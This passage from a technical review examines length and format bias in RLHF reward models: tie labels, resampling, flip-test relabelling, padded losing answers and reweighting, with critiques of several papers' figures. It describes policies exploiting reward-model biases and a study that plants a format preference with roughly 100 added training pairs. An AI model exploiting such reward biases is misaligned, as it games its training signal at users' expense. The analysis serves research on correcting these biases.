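| Change to the 1,000 pairs | b, length only | b, quality also measured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 |
| Add 1,000 ties | 0.41 | 0 |
| Add 400 pairs in which the padded version loses | 0 | −1.98 |
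| Add 1,000 pairs in which the padded version loses | −0.62 | −2.95 |
| Add 1,000 copies with lengths swapped and labels kept | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1,000 copies with lengths matched and labels kept | 0.85 | 0 |
| Add 1,000 equal-length pairs in which better content wins | 0.85 | −0.66 |
| Discard 400 pairs in which the longer answer won | 0 | −0.85 |

The model in the last column starts without a length bias and stays unbiased when the added pairs are ties or keep their labels. But the same 400 added pairs that repair the length-only model, in which the padded answer loses, make this one penalize length severely. The quality weight rises to 3.86 to compensate, and a longer answer then has to be better by about half the usual quality gap to score the same as a shorter one. A developer who knows only that longer answers win 70% of the time cannot tell which column applies.

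The penalty is so large partly because the added labels have no exceptions, while annotators in the original data make the opposite choice one time in ten. Equal-length pairs cause the same problem if the better content always wins in them, which raises the quality weight a from 2.20 to 3.19. Since the longer answer is usually better in the ordinary pairs, the higher a overstates how often it wins, and the length weight b falls to −0.66 to compensate. Matched copies that keep the annotators' occasional mistakes do not cause this.

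The values in the table are the best fit for a model with two parameters, and training of real reward models usually stops well before such a fit. After Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,000 pairs in which the padded answer lost, the models still chose the longer version more often than people did. The table is therefore more useful for the direction of each effect than for its size.

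Some experimental evidence supports combining ties with quality pairs. Srivastava and colleagues compared training on quality edits alone with training on the same kind of edits plus several types of tie, and every version with ties did better on average. Their quality edits do not hold length fixed, so this is only an indirect test of the equal-length argument. They also warn that a paraphrase labelled as a tie may differ in content from the original.

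The kept-label rule also assumes that annotators chose the original winner for its content. If they chose it for its length, a copy with swapped lengths trains the model to prefer the worse content. The length weight is still zero, because each copy mirrors its original, but the quality weight falls. Kim and colleagues reverse the label when they judge that length decided the original preference.

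### Resampling the existing pairs

Resampling balances the data without writing new answers. In the running example, the length balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried would discard 400 of the 700 pairs in which the longer answer won, leaving 300 wins each for longer and shorter answers.

That discards 40% of the data, and disproportionately removes pairs in which the better content won. If the discarded pairs are a random sample of the 700, the better content won in about 386 of the 400, so it wins in 86% of the remaining pairs instead of 90%.

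Discarding pairs by their winner also lowers b by 0.85, whatever its starting value, as the last row of the table shows. The chance of keeping a pair depends only on whether the longer answer won, so the cut multiplies the odds that the longer answer wins by 3/7, whether that answer is better or worse. If longer answers originally won more often only because they were better, a model trained on the balanced dataset learns to penalise length. The policy that Singhal and colleagues trained after balancing the Stack data wrote shorter answers than the starting model, which is consistent with a learned length penalty but does not prove there was one.

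A gentler version is possible. Zhang and colleagues set the proportions with a temperature τ. If the shares of longer and shorter winners are f₁ and f₂, the adjusted share of longer winners is

exp(f₁/τ) / (exp(f₁/τ) + exp(f₂/τ)).

With shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and a temperature of τ = 1, this gives a 60/40 split. The length-only model then learns b = 0.40, nearly the same as with 1,000 ties. Higher temperatures bring the split closer to even.

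Neither version separates length from the features that often accompany it. In each remaining pair, the longer answer may also have more examples, more headings or a more confident tone, and we can't tell which of these mattered just by making longer and shorter answers win equally often. A reward model could still score longer answers higher because they contain more examples. A similar effect may explain why the correlation between length and reward barely changed when Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD.

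Content-fixed pairs deal with this by keeping the other features as constant as the rewriter can. Resampling, though, uses only real answers, so it cannot introduce a rewriter's mistakes or style.

### When a tie is the wrong label

When the prompt specifies a length or format, the answer that follows it more closely should win. If someone asks for a brief answer about boiling water, the short version should win. If they ask for about 50 words, the 53-word padded version should beat the 23-word short one. The same applies to requests for a bulleted list or for plain text to use in an email. Labelling these pairs as ties teaches the reward model to ignore instructions. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai et al., 2026) treats following length instructions as a training goal alongside removing length bias.

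Labeling a pair a tie can also be wrong when the prompt includes nothing about length. By majority vote, people chose the longer version in only about a third of the length pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

That figure overstates people's dislike of the longer versions, because most pairs were decided two to one and a majority count doesn't distinguish these from unanimous ones. If every dissenting vote was for the other version, the longer versions received between 39% and 50% of all votes, depending on which version won the unanimous pairs. The Bradley-Terry model predicts individual choices, so the share of votes is a better guide than the majority count.

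The training target does not have to be a tie or a certain loss. If t is the probability that a person prefers the longer version, the loss

−t × log sigmoid(b) − (1 − t) × log sigmoid(−b)

is smallest at b = ln(t/(1 − t)). A tie sets t to 0.5. A certain loss sets it to zero, and on those pairs alone b would fall without limit. A vote share of 39% gives b = −0.43, and 50% gives zero. These votes therefore support anything from a mild penalty to none at all, and some of the longer answers contained extra facts as well as extra words.

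### Neutrality or a penalty on padding

The best argument for neutrality is that the right length depends on the reader and the request, so a general preference for short answers will sometimes be wrong. A developer who wants shorter answers can add a separate length penalty during policy training, where it is visible and easy to adjust, instead of building it into the reward model's quality scores. Ties also do no harm to an unbiased model, counteract bias in either direction, and cannot push b past zero even if too many are added.

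But a neutral reward doesn't discourage padding. When two versions have the same score, the optimal policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model does, so if the reference model is wordy, the policy will be too. Adding only tied pairs also leaves some of the bias in place if the rest of the data favours length, and best-of-N selection exploits whatever bias remains.

Supporters of a penalty can add that padding wastes the reader's time, so a careful judge should prefer the shorter of two answers with the same content. Labeling the padded version as the loser can also remove the bias that ties leave behind, because these labels keep lowering b until it reaches zero.

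The reward model could learn to penalise length in general. A policy amplifies a penalty just as it does a bonus. At b = −0.62 and β = 0.1, it writes the shorter version nearly 490 times as often as the longer one. If the reward model does not distinguish padding from explanation, the policy will drop useful explanations too.

Penalizing padding therefore makes most sense when the reward model measurably overrates it and people prefer the concise answer to that prompt. Even then, the data also needs pairs in which the longer answer wins because it adds something the person wanted, such as how much the boiling point drops with altitude. If the model's bias is small, unknown or already negative, labeling the padded pairs as ties is safer.

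## Rewriting answers to a matched length

In a pipeline by Kim and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026), a language model rewrites one answer in a pair to match the length of the other. If a reward model then changes its preference, the researchers conclude that the original preference was due to length and reverse the label. Policies trained with the resulting reward models wrote answers about half as long as before and won slightly more comparisons. But the reward models did little better than guessing on standard benchmarks, so it is unclear what improved the policies.

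### Separating content from length

In the usual picture of reward modelling, a prompt leads to an answer and the answer leads to a score. Kim and colleagues add two factors:

prompt → content and length → answer → score.

Content and length may also influence each other, since a writer with more to say usually writes more.

The method makes three assumptions. First, an answer can be separated, at least roughly, into content and length, which affect the score only through the text. Second, a rewriter can change either one without changing the other. Third, when two answers have about the same length, any difference in preference comes from the quality of their content.

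The last assumption is the weakest, because answers of equal length can still differ in tone, layout or confidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tone and similar factors would need their own nodes in the graph. They also assume that changing the layout leaves the content unchanged. A shortened answer may therefore also have been turned into a bulleted list, and a reward model that responds to the bullets would appear to respond to length.

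Answers fall into five bins by token count, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377. Two answers in the same bin count as equally long, so a 100-token answer matches a 200-token one. The top bin runs to 5,220 tokens, though only about 5.6% of answers exceed 512.

### The edits

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote the variants. Content-fixed edits change an answer's length while preserving its content, and length-fixed edits change the content while keeping the answer in the same length bin. The table gives invented examples of the main edits, applied to the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level."

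| Edit | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Content | It is worth noting that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. |
| Redundancy | Content | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. At sea level, then, its boiling point is 100 degrees Celsius. |
| Paraphrase | Content | At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100 degrees Celsius. |
| Format change | Content | • Boiling point of water at sea level: 100 degrees Celsius |
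| Removed detail | Length | Water boils at a high temperature at sea level. |
| Elaboration | Length | Water in an open pan boils at 100 degrees. |
| Substituted fact | Length | Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius at sea level. |

The content-fixed edits can also shorten an answer by deleting filler, pruning repetition or summarising. Another length-fixed edit turns figurative language into literal statements or vice versa. Both groups include combinations of edits.

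In training, every length-fixed variant is labeled as worse than the answer it came from. That label is appropriate when the variant contains a wrong fact or leaves out a detail, but it is less reliable for an elaboration, which may be as good as the original or better.

### The flip test

Take a pair in which a reward model scores answer A above answer B, and A is longer. The content-fixed edits produce shortened versions of A at B's length, written A′, and lengthened versions of B at A's length, written B′. A flip occurs when A′ scores below B, or when A scores below B′. The flip ratio is

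F = flipped comparisons / all comparisons with content-fixed variants.

A pair counts as length-biased if F is above 0.5. Suppose the prompt asks what temperature water boils at, answer A has 120 tokens, and answer B has 30. The test might go as follows, with three variants of each answer and invented scores.

| Comparison | Score on A's side | Score on B's side | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B as written | 1.0 | 0.6 | |
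| A with filler removed, against B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| A summarised, against B | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| A as a short list, against B | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| A against B with filler added | 1.0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| A against B with repetition added | 1.0 | 1.2 | Yes |
| A against B in a longer paraphrase | 1.0 | 0.9 | No |

Four of the six comparisons flip, so F is 0.67 and the pair counts as length-biased. The two that did not flip are discarded, and the other four become training pairs in which the version of B wins. Kim and colleagues' worked example describes only the shortened A losing to B, but their definition of a flip also covers lengthened versions of B, which would win under the same rule.

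The length-fixed variants then join the training data. A beats a version of itself with a wrong fact, for instance, and B beats a version of itself with a detail missing. Writing A″ for a degraded version of A, the intended ranking is

A″ < A′ = A < B.

In every training pair, the two answers have roughly the same length and differ in content. No pair compares an answer A with its rewrite A′, so treating the two as equal depends entirely on the rewriter having kept the meaning.

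The reward models learn from these pairs through a margin loss instead of the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − r(chosen) + r(rejected)).

If B scores 0.6 and the shortened A scores 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the loss is 0.4. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the model.

### From 699,000 pairs to 412,286

The source data was a collection of preference pairs from RLHFlow, an open project on RLHF, which combines seven datasets.

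| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs in the collection | 699,000 |
| Pairs with a longer chosen answer, one to three bins above the rejected one | 225,358 |
| Pairs sampled for rewriting | 50,000 |
| Variants written, about half of each kind | 945,000 |
| Pairs that went through the flip test | 49,861 |
| Pairs with a flip ratio above 0.5 | 23,651 (47.43%) |
| Flipped content-fixed variants kept | 198,778 |
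| Length-fixed variants kept | 213,699 |
| Training pairs after removal of duplicates | 412,286 |

Between writing and testing, a classifier checked the meaning of the variants and removed about 1% of them.

The 47.43% applies to a selected third of the collection, in which the preferred answer was clearly longer than the other. It does not measure how often length decides a preference in the remaining two-thirds.

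Within the flagged pairs, flips were very consistent. Each pair had about 9.5 content-fixed variants on average, and the flagged pairs had about 8.4 flips each. Kim and colleagues report that flip ratios cluster near 0 and 1, and they chose 0.5 as the cutoff because few ratios fall there. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of strong length bias. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the variants of an answer. If it tends to drop caveats when it shortens answers, or polish them when it lengthens them, those changes could flip every comparison in a pair.

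### What a flip can mean

The scores in the worked example have at least two explanations. Suppose first that the reward model gives A 0.5 for its content and 0.5 for its length, and gives B 0.6 for its content. Without the extra length, A scores 0.5 and loses to B. In this case, length decided the original preference, so reversing the label corrects it.

Now suppose the reward model's scores don't depend on length. It gives A 1.0 because A explains how much the boiling point drops with altitude. The shortened version has no room for that explanation and scores 0.5. B again scores higher, but the original preference was reasonable, and the new label trains the model to prefer the poorer content at B's length because shortening A removed its useful part. Lengthening B can cause the same error if the rewriter adds new facts.

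The flip test cannot distinguish these cases. Kim and colleagues selected pairs with a large difference in length, where shortening is most likely to remove content because a 300-token answer cannot always fit into 90 tokens.

Kim and colleagues removed the original labels, scored every pair with a reference reward model, and used that model's flipped preference as the new label, although an annotator could have settled the matter by comparing the shortened A with B. The original annotators had chosen the longer answer in all the sampled pairs. Wherever the reference model agreed with them and then flipped, the training data favours the answer they rejected. The formula also counts reversals in either direction, so a pair could count as length-biased even if the reference model first preferred the shorter answer.

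The quality of these labels depends on the reference model, which Kim and colleagues identify only as OpenLLaMA-3B. OpenLLaMA-3B is an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA, a general language model with no trained layer for scoring answers. If they added an untrained layer, its scores would be arbitrary. They may instead have meant the reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, which is also the baseline in their experiments. That model scores below chance on a standard benchmark. Its accuracy on pairs of matched length is unknown, though it could be higher because length may cause some of its errors.

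If the baseline were the reference, it would already rank every flipped pair the way the new label does, because its own scores supplied the label. Retraining it on those pairs could only widen the score gaps to the margin of 0.5, so any new information would have to come from the length-fixed pairs.

The bins may also reintroduce a length bias. An answer shortened to fit a lower bin may end up near the top of that bin, and an answer lengthened to fit a higher bin may end up near the bottom. In the worked example, the shortened A might have 40 tokens against B's 30, and the lengthened B might have 100 against A's 120. B would be the shorter answer in both pairs, and B wins every flipped pair. If this usually happens, the data contains a mild penalty on length.

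### The claim that length stops mattering

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues state as an inequality how insensitive to length their training should make a reward model. Write R(c, ℓ) for the score of an answer with content c and length ℓ. Then, for all different contents c and c′ and all different lengths ℓ and ℓ′,

sup sigmoid(R(c, ℓ) − R(c, ℓ′)) ≤ inf sigmoid(R(c, ℓ) − R(c′, ℓ)).

Here sup is the largest value over all answers and inf is the smallest. The left side is meant to be the effect of length and the right side the effect of content, so the largest effect of length should not exceed the smallest effect of content. The paper asserts that training can produce such a model but does not prove it.

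Taken literally, the inequality also rules out any useful reward model, because only a model that gives every answer the same score satisfies it. Each side is the probability that one answer beats another, and the inequality must hold for both orders of a pair. If good content beats bad content with probability 0.9, then bad beats good with probability 0.1, so no length effect may exceed 0.1. But if a short answer beats a long one with probability 0.1, the long one beats the short one with probability 0.9, which exceeds that limit.

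Measuring each effect by its distance from one half would express the evident intent, but the requirement would still be very strong, because the most extreme padding would have to matter less than the most trivial change in content. Equal-length pairs also affect the weight on length only indirectly.

### The reward models

The baseline was an OpenLLaMA-3B reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Kim and colleagues retrained it in two ways, once by updating all its parameters and once with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. They also trained a reward model directly from OpenLLaMA-3B on the same 412,286 pairs, without any ordinary annotated pairs.

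For comparison, they rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model with two output layers, one tied to length and the other pushed to be uncorrelated with it, and discarded the length layer before reinforcement learning.

The main test of length bias uses votes from Chatbot Arena. Kim and colleagues kept pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer and the two answers were at least two length bins apart, then counted how often each reward model also scored the shorter answer higher. They also used both versions of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

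| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench-1 average | RewardBench-2 average | Shorter-winner pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.8 | 48.5 | 33.4 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 25.0 as printed, 29.3 recalculated | 24.9 |
| Baseline, fully retrained | 49.1 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 27.6 | 49.3 |
| Baseline, retrained with LoRA | 73.2 | 49.6 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 28.8 | 24.8 |
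| OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the new pairs | 46.6 | 49.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 27.8 | 50.8 |
| ODIN, rebuilt | 49.9 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 21.9 | 46.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

On pairs where the shorter answer was labeled the winner, full retraining raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. The baseline had chosen the longer answer three times out of four, while the retrained model chose it about half the time and so no longer favored length on these pairs. But random guessing would also score 50% here, and a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

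Kim and colleagues report accuracy only on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Accuracy on pairs in which the longer answer is better would help distinguish an unbiased reward model from one that guesses at random. Chen and colleagues reported both figures for the original ODIN, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when the shorter answer was better and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when the longer answer was better. Overall accuracy stayed near 70%, so the model clearly kept much of its ability to pick the better answer.

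Their RewardBench-1 results look more like guessing. They describe the retrained models as more stable across categories, and the scores are more even, because every category moved towards 50%. Safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%, but chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The average rose two points to 50.6%.

The baseline model had little general ability to preserve. In *RewardBench* (2024), it scored 48.8% overall, compared with 50% for random scores, and finished third from the bottom. It did well on easy chat questions but badly on safety and reasoning, where it chose the wrong answer about two times in three. Raising accuracy from that level to 50% removes a systematic error but adds little ability to recognise the right answer.

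*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives each question one correct answer among four, so guessing scores only 25%. Its Ties category works differently, and Kim and colleagues leave it out. The baseline's scores in the other five categories average 29.3%, but the printed average is 25.0%. The printed averages for the other four models match their category scores. With the corrected figure, the baseline ranks first and the apparent improvement disappears.

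Factuality is the one category that shows learning. The fully retrained model scored 46.1% on it, compared with 36.4% for the baseline and 25% for guessing. With 475 questions, chance would very rarely produce a score that high. The version trained directly from OpenLLaMA-3B scored 41.6%. Malik and colleagues made some of the wrong answers in this category by prompting a model to include subtle factual errors, which is close to what the substituted-fact edit does. The length-fixed pairs, whose labels come from the edit and not from the reference model, probably taught the reward models to detect such errors. On the other four categories, the retrained model scored within about six points of chance, and below chance on three of them.

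Retraining may therefore have removed the length bias partly by erasing the baseline's general preferences, since the data contained no ordinary pairs to preserve them. The version that started from OpenLLaMA-3B, which had no earlier preferences to erase, gave almost the same results. Retraining with LoRA, which changes far less of the model, left both the chat accuracy and the length bias intact.

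Model size does not adequately explain the low scores. Malik and colleagues list a newer reward model with 3 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, that averages 76% on the same five categories. OpenLLaMA-3B dates from 2023, and results on such a weak baseline are poor evidence of how the method would affect a current reward model.

### The policies

The policy results are better evidence that the method was useful. Kim and colleagues first trained OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users, then ran PPO from that model with different reward models. They evaluated the policies with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, here Llama-2-7B-chat. Its length-controlled win rate uses logistic regression to adjust for differences in length between the two models' answers.

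| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| PPO with the baseline reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| PPO with ODIN, rebuilt | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| PPO with OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the new pairs | 36.06% | 30.69% | 1,072 |
| PPO with the fully retrained baseline | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

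Kim and colleagues label the lengths as tokens, though AlpacaEval normally counts characters. Their appendix also swaps the results in the last two rows. The lengths in their later tests fit the appendix better, so the 37.18% may belong to the reward model trained without ordinary preference pairs. The two results are so close that the swap hardly affects the comparison with the baseline.

The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, from 18.97% to 37.18%, but the plain win rate rose only from 28.45% to 32.55%. Most of the length-controlled gain comes from the length adjustment, which lowers the baseline policy's score for its long answers and raises the new policy's score for its short ones. Still, the new policy's answers won slightly more often without the adjustment while being 45% shorter, and all six runs with the new reward models beat all three baseline runs on plain win rate.

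Further tests compared the policies with two newer 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Against Llama-3-8B, the plain win rate rose from 3.4% to about 4.4%, and the length-controlled rate from 2.0% to about 6.2%. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the plain rate rose from 8.4% to about 9.4%, and the length-controlled rate from 7.1% to 12.5%. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the gain in plain win rate shrank to about one point, and all these policies lost at least nine in ten comparisons.

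Kim and colleagues sometimes describe the Llama models as judges, but the sharp drop in win rates suggests that they were opponents. A stronger opponent would lower every policy's win rate, which a new judge ordinarily would not do. The judge's identity is therefore unclear.

The reward model improved the policy in all six runs, although it does about as well as chance on most benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly contain answers from stronger models, whereas in PPO the reward model ranks the answers of one weak policy and may be able to detect their gross faults. A purely arbitrary reward would be unlikely to improve the policy so consistently.

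Kim and colleagues' plots show almost no relation between score and length on RewardBench, yet the policies trained with these reward models gave answers half as long. A reward model that ignored length, and everything that goes with it, would not push the policy towards shorter answers. On the policy's own outputs, the reward models must therefore have favoured shorter answers or something that accompanied them, such as less rambling. The mild length penalty that wide bins could introduce is another possible explanation.

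The baseline reward model strongly favoured longer answers but did not lengthen the policy's answers, possibly because they could not get much longer. Kim and colleagues cut their training texts at 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, which is close to the average length of the starting model's answers. If many of those answers ran on until they hit a limit, almost any reward that trained the policy to stop earlier could have helped.

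The ODIN policy seems to rule this out, since its answers were just as short and won only 11% of comparisons. But Kim and colleagues trained it with different PPO software and settings. They also describe those settings inconsistently, giving a maximum answer length of 128 tokens in the text and 1,024 in a table. The policy's poor result could come from the training run rather than the reward model.

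A cleaner control would be to run the same PPO setup with a reward based only on how close a response is to about 1,100 characters. When Singhal and colleagues tried a similar length-only reward, their policies won nearly as many comparisons as policies trained with a learned reward model. If such a policy matched the 32.55% plain win rate here, the gain would not come from better judgement of content.

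## Adding padded and reformatted losing answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote the rejected answer to be longer or more structured, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. They built only about a thousand pairs per attribute and kept the original labels, whereas Kim and colleagues relabelled pairs with a flip test. The models then favoured long answers less often, but their agreement with people about length hardly improved, and their agreement about lists may have got worse.

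### The recipe

The pairs come from the Skywork collection, the reward models' original training data. The recipe has four steps.

1. Label both answers in each pair for the attribute. GPT-4o decides whether an answer is a list, and a count gives its length.
2. Select pairs in which neither answer shows the attribute.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the attribute, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
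4. Fine-tune the reward model to score the original chosen answer above the rewrite, in some runs with extra pairs from Chatbot Arena.

Here are two such pairs for the question "At what temperature does water boil?", built from the same rejected answer.

| Role | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Higher up it boils at a lower temperature, because the air pressure is lower. | 23 |
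| Rejected | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Higher up it boils at a higher temperature, because the air pressure is lower. | 23 |
| Rejected, padded | At sea level, the temperature at which water boils is 100 degrees Celsius. Higher up, on the other hand, the temperature at which water boils is higher than it is at sea level, and the reason for this is that the air pressure higher up is lower. | 47 |
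| Rejected, as a list | • At sea level: water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. • Higher up: it boils at a higher temperature, because the air pressure is lower. | 23 |

In the length pair, the chosen answer beats the padded losing answer, and in the format pair, it beats the losing answer reformatted as a list. Neither pair holds content fixed, because the losing answer also gets the fact wrong.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, and padding an answer adds 0.8 to its score. The gap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Padding the rejected answer raises its score to 1.3, so the gap becomes −0.3 and the loss rises to 0.85. Training can reduce that loss by lowering the bonus for length or by giving more weight to the correct fact. If the chosen answer already scored 3.0, it would still beat the padded one by 1.7, and the pair would change the model much less.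 Training on padded answers therefore changes the model most on pairs where padding makes the worse answer win.

This also makes it gentler than pairs in which the padded version loses to a shorter version of itself. Take the earlier example of 1,000 pairs and a model that measures quality perfectly, and add 400 pairs made by this recipe. Assume that the answers start at equal length, that padding adds one unit, and that annotators chose the better content 90% of the time. The better content then wins 675 times and loses 115 times when it is longer, and wins 585 times and loses 25 times when it is shorter. With a as the weight on quality and b as the weight on length,

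a + b = ln(675/115) = 1.77

a − b = ln(585/25) = 3.15,

so b is −0.69. The same number of content-fixed pairs gave −1.98. The recipe still creates a length penalty in a model that had none, but only about a third as large.

### Which length pairs qualify

As written, the second step cannot work for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues count the longer answer in a pair as the biased one, so one answer always shows the attribute unless both are the same length. They do not say how they chose their 1,000 length pairs.

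Padding a losing answer does not always make it longer than the winner. If the chosen answer has 200 words and the rejected one has 60, padding the rejected one to 120 words still leaves it 80 words shorter. Training on that pair strengthens the model's preference for length. If both answers start at about 100 words, the padded one will be longer, and training on the pair weakens that preference. Since the models' preference for length fell, most of the padded answers were probably longer than the winners. Anyone repeating the method can ensure this by keeping only the pairs in which the padded answer is longer.

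### Training and results for length

For length, the researchers used only the 1,000 rewritten pairs. For lists, they used 750 rewritten pairs and 250 sampled from Chatbot Arena to keep the data closer to ordinary conversations. They trained with LoRA for three epochs.

The training settings capped texts at 512 tokens, and padded answers are more likely to exceed that limit. If the software truncated the answers that did, the reward model may have learned to penalize unfinished text as well as padding.

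The table gives the changes in skew and miscalibration rates after fine-tuning, in percentage points, averaged over the four reward models, with 95% intervals.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
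| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Length skew fell from 60.1% to about 45%, still about 11 points above the human rate of 33.7%. The drop in miscalibration was too small to distinguish from no change.

Both results are consistent with training that reduced the models' preference for length without teaching them when people prefer longer answers. If every changed choice went from the longer version to the shorter one, then to lower skew by 15.2 points and miscalibration by 3.4, the new choices would have to agree with people on 9.3% of all pairs and disagree on 5.9%. That would make 61% of the switches correct. Switching to the shorter version at random would do about as well, because people chose it in 66% of pairs.

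The intervals are probably too wide. Their width matches a calculation that treats the scores before and after training as coming from two separate sets of 89 pairs, when both come from the same 89. A paired calculation for one model, with switches in only one direction as above, would put the change in miscalibration between about −11.5 and 4.7 points, a range that still includes zero.

The improvements were much clearer for jargon and vagueness. People disliked both, but the models scored them too highly, so always marking the altered answer as the loser was correct for most pairs.

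### Training on several attributes at once

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each.

| Attribute | Skew before | Skew after | People | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% | −3.6 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | just over 23% | 20.9% | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | not stated | −17.9 |

Training with 500 length pairs, half as many as before, gave almost the same length skew. Either 500 were enough, or the other pairs helped, which is possible because vague answers that touch on many topics are often wordy too. The average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 points, whereas training on one attribute at a time had left it almost unchanged. The researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of the models' downstream usefulness, and they did not use the models to train a policy.

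*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the choice of attribute. A trained model describes what appears to drive a reward model's preferences, and the researchers keep only the features unrelated to quality. They then add each feature to rejected answers and fine-tune the reward model to prefer the chosen answers, as in the recipe above.

### Why the same recipe failed on lists

Miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The models had initially preferred lists as often as people did, so the new pairs pushed them below the human rate. The interval for the change includes zero, so chance could explain the rise, but one would expect a rise from the data.

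The 250 sampled pairs were too few to prevent this. Even if all 250 compared a list with prose and lists won 65.5% of the time, as in the Skywork data, lists would win 164 of the 1,000 training pairs and lose 836.

### How little data can create a format preference

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately added a format bias. They took 71,600 preference pairs whose answers differed clearly in quality score, removed those that contained the format being tested, and added pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the format. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on this data. The table gives the share of 200 test pairs in which the formatted version scored higher, with ties counted as half.

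| Pairs added | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, the smallest addition was about 100 pairs and the 0.7% addition was about 500. So about 100 pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists in a model that had none.

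This result is less surprising than the added pairs' 0.7% share of the dataset suggests. The researchers had removed the formatted answers, so almost no other pair compared a list with prose. The added pairs supplied nearly all of the evidence about lists, and their labels all favored the same format. Format was also meant to be the only difference between the two answers, so the model could not predict the label from content. It could do so with the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, which may be one reason why 750 of those pairs lowered structure skew by only ten points.

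Policy training then amplified the preference. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO increased the use of bold text and lists in a model that already favored them, even when the reward model was trained on the data without formatted answers. The effect was stronger with PPO and with repeated rounds of DPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring the policy's newest answers.

Correcting another bias can also strengthen a reward model's preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues compared OffsetBias with the reward model it was trained from. The original model preferred lists in 68.5% of pairs, and OffsetBias preferred them in 84%. Preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. The debiasing data did not address format, so a developer who adds pairs to correct length bias should also measure format bias before and after adding them.

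### Deleting or reweighting formatted pairs

Deleting every pair that contains the unwanted format is simpler than rewriting answers, but it can discard much of the data. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their pairs when they removed those containing bold text or lists. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 49.0% of test pairs, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. Its RewardBench accuracy also fell, from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the same 89.0% and 92.5% for its standard model, which suggests that it reused these results rather than replicating them independently.

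Changing how much each pair counts keeps more of the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimated how each Skywork pair affected a reward model's benchmark losses and weighted the pairs accordingly. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The model did worse on one safety subset, a decline the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs. Reweighting the existing data was therefore enough to reduce the reliance on style substantially, without new text that a rewriter might have distorted.

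Another approach leaves the training data unchanged. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that respond to formatting such as bold markers. Similar features appear in the early layers of different reward models, so the same set can reduce format bias in several of them. Wang and colleagues report that its best gain on the same hard questions was 13.2 points. Neither approach identifies which prompts call for a list.

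### Separating format from length

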